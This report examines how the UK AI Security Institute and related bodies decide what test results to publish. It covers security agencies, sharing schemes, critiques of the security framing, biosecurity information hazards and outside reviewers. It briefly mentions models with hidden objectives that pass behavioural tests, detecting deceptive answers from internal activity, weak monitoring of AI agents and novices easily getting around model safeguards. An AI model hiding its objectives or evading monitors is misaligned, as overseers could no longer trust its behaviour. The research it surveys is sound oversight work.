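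The institute publicly reported an embarrassing failure of its own even though it was getting help from the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency. The NCSC had moved from giving general advice to reviewing particular designs and helping to secure the institute's systems. They worked more closely than in 2023, but the institute remained in charge of testing. The public record does not show whether the NCSC sees reports before they are published or can ask for cuts.

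The security agencies also have some influence on what the institute studies. In its research agenda, UK AISI says its list of priority risks may change as it gathers views from across "governments, society and national security", but does not say how much weight it gives each group.

The institute's more direct link to GCHQ is its director, Adam Beaumont, whom it named in December 2025. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute describes him as interim director and GCHQ's former chief AI officer. A director has far more say over publication than the head of GCHQ had as one of several advisers in 2023. However, the institute published reports on named models more often in 2026, so Beaumont's background is poor evidence of a more secretive policy.

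Much less is public about the institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), although Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's staff already worked closely with it. None of the titles or summaries on the institute's list mentions Dstl. The partnership may have produced little, or its results may be among those the institute does not publish. Defence scientists would naturally work on dangerous chemistry and biology, which are also the subjects the public knows least about.

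The number of staff the institute has on loan from GCHQ, the NCSC or Dstl is not public. Job advertisements are a poor guide to the number, because British civil servants need a basic security check whatever they work on, and a post that requires a higher clearance may involve only occasional contact with secret material. In Parliament, ministers have named the institute's partners and the risks it studies, but they have not said how many results it has classified or withheld for other reasons.

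### Other countries and a rule for sharing

By February 2026, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name included neither "safety" nor "security", which suited a group whose British and American members no longer used the same word for their work.

The network kept to shared testing methods. In July 2025 its members published the results of a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. A year later they met in Seoul to continue work on good practice in evaluation. The UK institute also made agreements with individual countries. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia to share research findings, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany.

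In early 2025 France announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, and gave security officials a formal role from the start. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry. This is a stronger formal tie than the UK institute has with any security agency. But INESIA brings together existing bodies, including the civilian computer science institute Inria, and its members can publish their own research, so its place in government doesn't reliably predict how secretive it will be.

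An institute with so many partners needs a way to decide who should see what, and Thurnherr proposed one for the UK and US institutes in 2025. In her account, sharing builds trust between governments, lets smaller institutes contribute sooner, and helps governments agree on standards so that companies don't face conflicting demands. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

She suggests asking whether information that seems useful to share includes a company's secrets, and whether leaking it could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. The answers sort the information into three groups.

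| Group | Examples | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share with the whole network by default |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed test methods, results after a model's release, forecasts of future abilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

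The UK institute's conduct fits the scheme fairly well. It releases its testing software to everyone but shared early results on Claude only with the United States. It also published hacking scores, a kind of result Thurnherr would weigh case by case.

The scheme's weakness is its broad categories, as Thurnherr acknowledges. She notes that results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another, and suggests dividing the categories further. The institute roughly does this by treating hacking and biology separately. She also warns that sharing too much can lead every institute to adopt the same methods and therefore miss the same faults.

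Her proposal is about sharing between governments and does not settle what the public should see. Under these rules, an institute could give allied governments its full biology results and still publish only an odds ratio.

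## What researchers argued about security framing and secrecy

In 2025 and 2026, academics and AI-safety researchers expanded the first reactions to the institutes' new names into longer arguments. They mostly criticized the institutes' mandates and the quality of their tests. Fewer discussed what the institutes should publish, and people worried about catastrophe often agreed with people worried about discrimination on that question.

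### Which harms count

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used six standards from political theory to rate six ways of governing AI, from American courts' oversight of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary promises. Each rating is strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Standard | UK institute | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: reasons that those affected could accept | Strained | Ministers created it without legislation and later narrowed its scope |
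| Accountability: a duty to explain, with consequences | Adequate | Published reports, free testing software, scrutiny by Parliament |
| Corrigibility: power to correct or halt an AI system | Failing | It cannot compel access or block a release |
| Non-domination: a way for those affected to challenge decisions | Strained | Companies can stop cooperating, and some social harms are out of scope |
| Subsidiarity: authority at the right level | Adequate | It shares its tools and works with other countries |
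| Resilience: the ability to survive stress | Strained | It has no legal basis, and nothing would replace it |

Rost objects to the security framing mainly because the institute's mandate excludes bias, discrimination and wider social harms. He argues that this raises doubts about whose concerns the institute serves, and leaves the people affected with less chance to challenge it. He is fairly positive about the institute's openness, rating its accountability above that of the EU's AI Act and finding it more transparent than any voluntary scheme run by companies.

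The institute's one failing grade is unrelated to its name, because the institute has never had the power to stop a release. The ratings are Rost's own judgement, and he warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases. Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote in April 2026 that the US had withdrawn from joint testing, but the UK and US institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The institute he rated has also continued to study political persuasion and emotional dependence, so the clearest loss is its work on bias.

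One could defend a narrow mandate as a division of labour, since DSIT had argued that only governments could run national security tests. Anyone can test a public chatbot for bias, as Smith's team at Berkeley did with ChatGPT, but a university would struggle to test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. This defence is weaker for unreleased models, because companies give very few outsiders early access.

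In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to any narrowing of the subject. They define AI safety as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and want people to judge each effort on its merits. They criticize AI-safety researchers, who often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. On this account, researchers as well as ministers were narrowing the subject. But a broad definition does not settle what an institute with limited staff should study first.

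None of this explains how a security label could lead to secrecy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) comes closer by studying "securitization" in the United States, in which people present a technology as a security issue that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. That treatment could include exemptions from ordinary openness. However, the paper analyzes how people talked about AI in 25 public statements, which can't show what an agency withheld. The US center also did not have the word "security" in its name when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing in 2026.

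### Safety engineering without the limits

Khlaaf criticised the UK institute's defence partnership on the day the institute was renamed. Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), a colleague at the AI Now Institute, made a broader argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI developers and AI-safety groups took over the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped its most important part, an agreed limit on risk.

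In older industries, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within its limit. Under the strictest level of one common industrial standard, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

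Khlaaf and Myers West find that most AI testing is done without a set limit or a specific use in mind. They compare a general test of a model's abilities to certifying "vehicles" without asking whether the vehicle is an airliner. Such a test cannot show that a model is fit to select military targets. They say the UK institute and a Pentagon task force take this approach. They also argue that loose use of the word "safety" made it easy for Vance to mock "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech that also called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

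Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on the history of risk analysis and a close reading of companies' safety frameworks. This evidence supports their point about military systems well, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the institutes, which assess what a person could do with a general-purpose model. The UK institute also says explicitly that it does not certify anything as safe. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can make capability tests useful.

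Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed many claims about AI's abilities as speculative, but the Hugging Face break-in and the Zero Energy result have made that part of their paper out of date. Neither event settles how much risk the public should accept, or who should decide. The NSA director's secret threshold for "covered" models is the kind of decision they wanted elected representatives and regulators to debate, although it does not define acceptable risk. They mentioned secrecy only briefly, warning that companies hide how they build models and armed forces classify how they use them. Their main complaint was about an institute's methods and mandate, and it would apply equally to one that published everything.

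### A retreat from verification

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat the renamings as part of a wider "verification retreat". They note that both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and that the titles of the international summits changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They argue that over the same period the largest AI companies apart from Anthropic moved away from ambitious research into what happens inside models.

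Their underlying technical argument is that new laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but outside testers mostly see only what a model does. If a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model would behave equally well in the test either way, a clean result gives the tester no reason to change that estimate.

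Seth and Sankarapu measure the problem by ranking access on five levels, from seeing a model's outputs to working inside a state facility. For each law or guideline, they compare the access that its evidence assumes with the access that independent testers can get, and they call any shortfall an "audit gap". They coded 21 legal and policy documents, and in all seven of their main cases, testers lacked the access needed to check at least one claim.

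Better evidence would come from a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent testers rarely have the access these methods require.

The link to the renamings is much weaker than the technical argument. Seth and Sankarapu accept that each change had its own cause and that outside testing, including the UK institute's, grew in the same period. The institute also increased its alignment research, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. It is hard to describe this work as a retreat from catastrophic risk, despite the institute's new name.

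Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check behind it, even if the claim is true. Secrecy makes the UK institute's statement that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks fragile, because nobody outside the institute has the numbers behind it.

### The case for openness

In November 2024, Columbia University and Mozilla brought together more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), argue that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can find faults, developers can fix them without waiting for one company, and people from different cultures can test for harms that the makers missed. The contributors included Khlaaf and staff from Google DeepMind and Meta.

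Their main precedent is cybersecurity, and they quote the US agency CISA's view that publishing security tools generally helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. They also acknowledge gaps in open safety work, including too few tests in languages other than English and weak defences against malicious instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads.

François and colleagues were discussing models and tools that anyone can use, not government test results. Their argument fits Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, particularly well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to test models in their study of biological risk, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The cybersecurity precedent is a poor guide to results from testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off, because attackers do not already have that model. The precedent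 also depends on defenders responding quickly, which is harder with a biological virus than with a software flaw.

AI-safety researchers had argued for openness before the institutes existed. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano, who later joined the US center, argued that sharing this information significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. He favored sharing test tasks and results, and even small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this might attract more investment in AI but thought the benefit was worth it.

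Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also came to oppose developing AGI in secret. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he warned that a company might build human-level AI and hide it for months, with White House help. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts for fear of leaks. He once thought openness would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race anyway and that foreign spies will learn what the public does not. He notes that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

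Kokotajlo wants companies to keep the model weights secure, but he also wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and at least 10,000 outside researchers to be able to test them. He admits that this would let dangerous people learn some things sooner, and that he is not confident in his policy proposals. His scenario is a forecast about companies more than government testers, but in it he anticipated one feature of the American framework of August 2026, whose rules only officials and participating companies could see.

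### Dangerous findings

Biosecurity specialists have the most direct argument for withholding results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, distinguishes in its *Issue Brief* between information hazards, where a published fact helps someone do harm, and attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a possibility they might otherwise have missed. The Forum therefore recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will create neither hazard.

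The methods testers use to draw out dangerous abilities are especially sensitive because attackers could use them too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities may be sensitive to share.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how far this caution should go. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one expert wanted to limit secrecy so that more people could help solve problems, another wanted more open discussion of threats, and a third stressed handling information carefully for the sake of diplomacy.

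Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

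That last figure could encourage someone to try. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this attention hazard but still published their results and named the main models, leaving out operational detail. Their decision was easier than a government tester's often is, because the models were already public. The study involved no laboratory work, and the participants knew whether they had AI, but it shows that a team can publish a worrying biology result and name the models without publishing instructions.

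### Tests that lose their value

Another reason for secrecy is that a test may stop working once people can read it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that outsiders can check and repeat an open test, but its questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune their systems to it. The paper proposes a "sealed exam" instead.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when a few of their human participants found the questions from two public tests online. The team stopped collecting data on one test early. The other test was LAB-Bench, which the US center had used in 2024 for its published biology results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies and found that models had quickly reached the top scores on the public biology tests. Most of the companies' other tests were so opaque that Epoch AI could say very little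 about their quality.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five ways a test score can mislead, and keeping the questions secret prevents only one. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that whoever owns a private test controls the questions, the scoring and who may take it, so outsiders cannot tell real ability from a favourable choice of questions. That objection applies to the US center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which private tests accounted for much of the gap between Chinese and American models.

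The risk that models will be trained on test questions is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but not the scores, sample sizes or model names, since nobody can train a model on those.

### Access, money and political support

Some people accepted the security label because a security body can hire people with clearances and learn from agencies that study weapons, and may find it easier to win over politicians who dislike the word "safety". UK AISI lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power.

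The new name explains little of this, because the institute's predecessor already had £100 million and security officials on its advisory board. The evidence better supports Transformer's prediction that a less divisive name would protect the safety work, since the institute's alignment research grew after the renaming. But nobody can know whether ministers would have cut that research under the old name.

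Access is also less certain than the argument implies. UK AISI says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches, but The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. The article also reported that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 showed that security status does not guarantee even basic access.

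### Where the two groups divide

Academics who study social harms and researchers who study catastrophic risk disagree mainly about what the mandate should cover. Rost counts the loss of bias work as damage to the institute's legitimacy, while Transformer was willing to give up that work to avoid political conflict. The two groups also disagree about evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West see general capability tests as a poor substitute for safety engineering, but many AI-safety researchers consider them the best available warning of a disaster.

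Neither group is united on publication, but people in both want to know which models the testers examined and how well the tests worked. Kokotajlo wants to publish what the newest models can do, to help prevent catastrophe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio and Stanford, also recommends detailed reporting by default. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, but in some respects even it would publish more than the UK institute did.

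### Dividing results into tiers

The Forum proposes three tiers for biology results: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. The table compares the Forum's advice with the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Information | Frontier Model Forum's advice | UK institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of models | Public if the model is already available, unless the results make this dangerous | Withheld |
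| How well participants performed | Public | An odds ratio for novices, without success rates |
| Detailed methods of uplift studies | Trusted experts or private | Withheld |
| The fact that an unnamed model's safeguards failed | Trusted experts | Public |
| How to break a particular model's safeguards | Private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months | Withheld |

The institute was more open than the Forum about failed safeguards, but less open about the novices' success rates. The Forum considers publishing such figures unlikely to increase the risk. Its members are AI companies with commercial reasons for caution, so its advice is a fairly undemanding standard of openness for a public body.

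The tiers could themselves reveal test results. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a tester claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model does have the ability, testers may keep most of the details private. An institute that followed this rule consistently would publish shorter reports on dangerous models than on harmless ones, and readers would soon learn that a short report meant a dangerous model.

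Other researchers publish the safe parts of a study and restrict access to the dangerous ones. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal hazardous biomedical information, publicly releases its scoring rules, code, overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios, but restricts access to other material. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) similarly sorts biological data into five levels of sensitivity, with no restrictions on the lowest level, which covers the vast majority of data. Both approaches require an expert to review the material and decide what is dangerous, which takes time and can go wrong.

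*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of detail at which companies could share results with outside testers. At the middle level, a company explains its method and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals, but not full transcripts. If the UK institute published as much about its laboratory studies, a biologist could judge how strong the evidence was.

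### Outside reviewers

When details must stay secret, someone independent can check them. McCaslin and colleagues propose a checklist for companies' reports on chemical and biological tests, including the exact model, the number of questions, the margin of error and the results that would have changed the conclusion. A company could omit a sensitive item if it gave the details to a third party, whose statement would appear in the report. They suggest an AI safety or security institute as the third party.

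The idea works less well when an institute itself withholds the details. The institute would then need an outside checker, such as another country's institute or a group of academics with security clearances. An institute that routinely keeps its findings private is also less convincing when it vouches for anyone else.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside reviewers, though it was designed for AI companies. Reviewers would work inside a company with roughly the access of a senior employee and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove security or trade secrets, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The reviewers would tell readers whether the missing material affected their conclusions.

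Outside reviewers have worked inside AI companies before. In early 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They described what they could not see, but the terms let OpenAI remove almost any non-public information. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised reviewers access similar to an employee's.

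Charnock and colleagues also consider weaker forms of disclosure. One is to announce only that a review took place, which protects secrets but can make people think the reviewers found nothing wrong. The US center came close to this in May 2026, when it announced that it had done more than 40 evaluations in total.

Deep access requires security checks and supervision, which slow the work, and reviewers who stay for months may grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and making them wait before taking a job with the company they reviewed, but few qualified people are available to rotate.

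Clearances would be a further problem at a government institute, because officials would decide who could review their work. They could also lawfully stop a reviewer from publishing classified findings. American rules forbid officials to classify information just to avoid embarrassment, but readers cannot tell from a blacked-out page whether officials followed the rules. A cleared reviewer could at least say publicly whether the hidden pages would change the published conclusion, if officials agreed to this before the review began.
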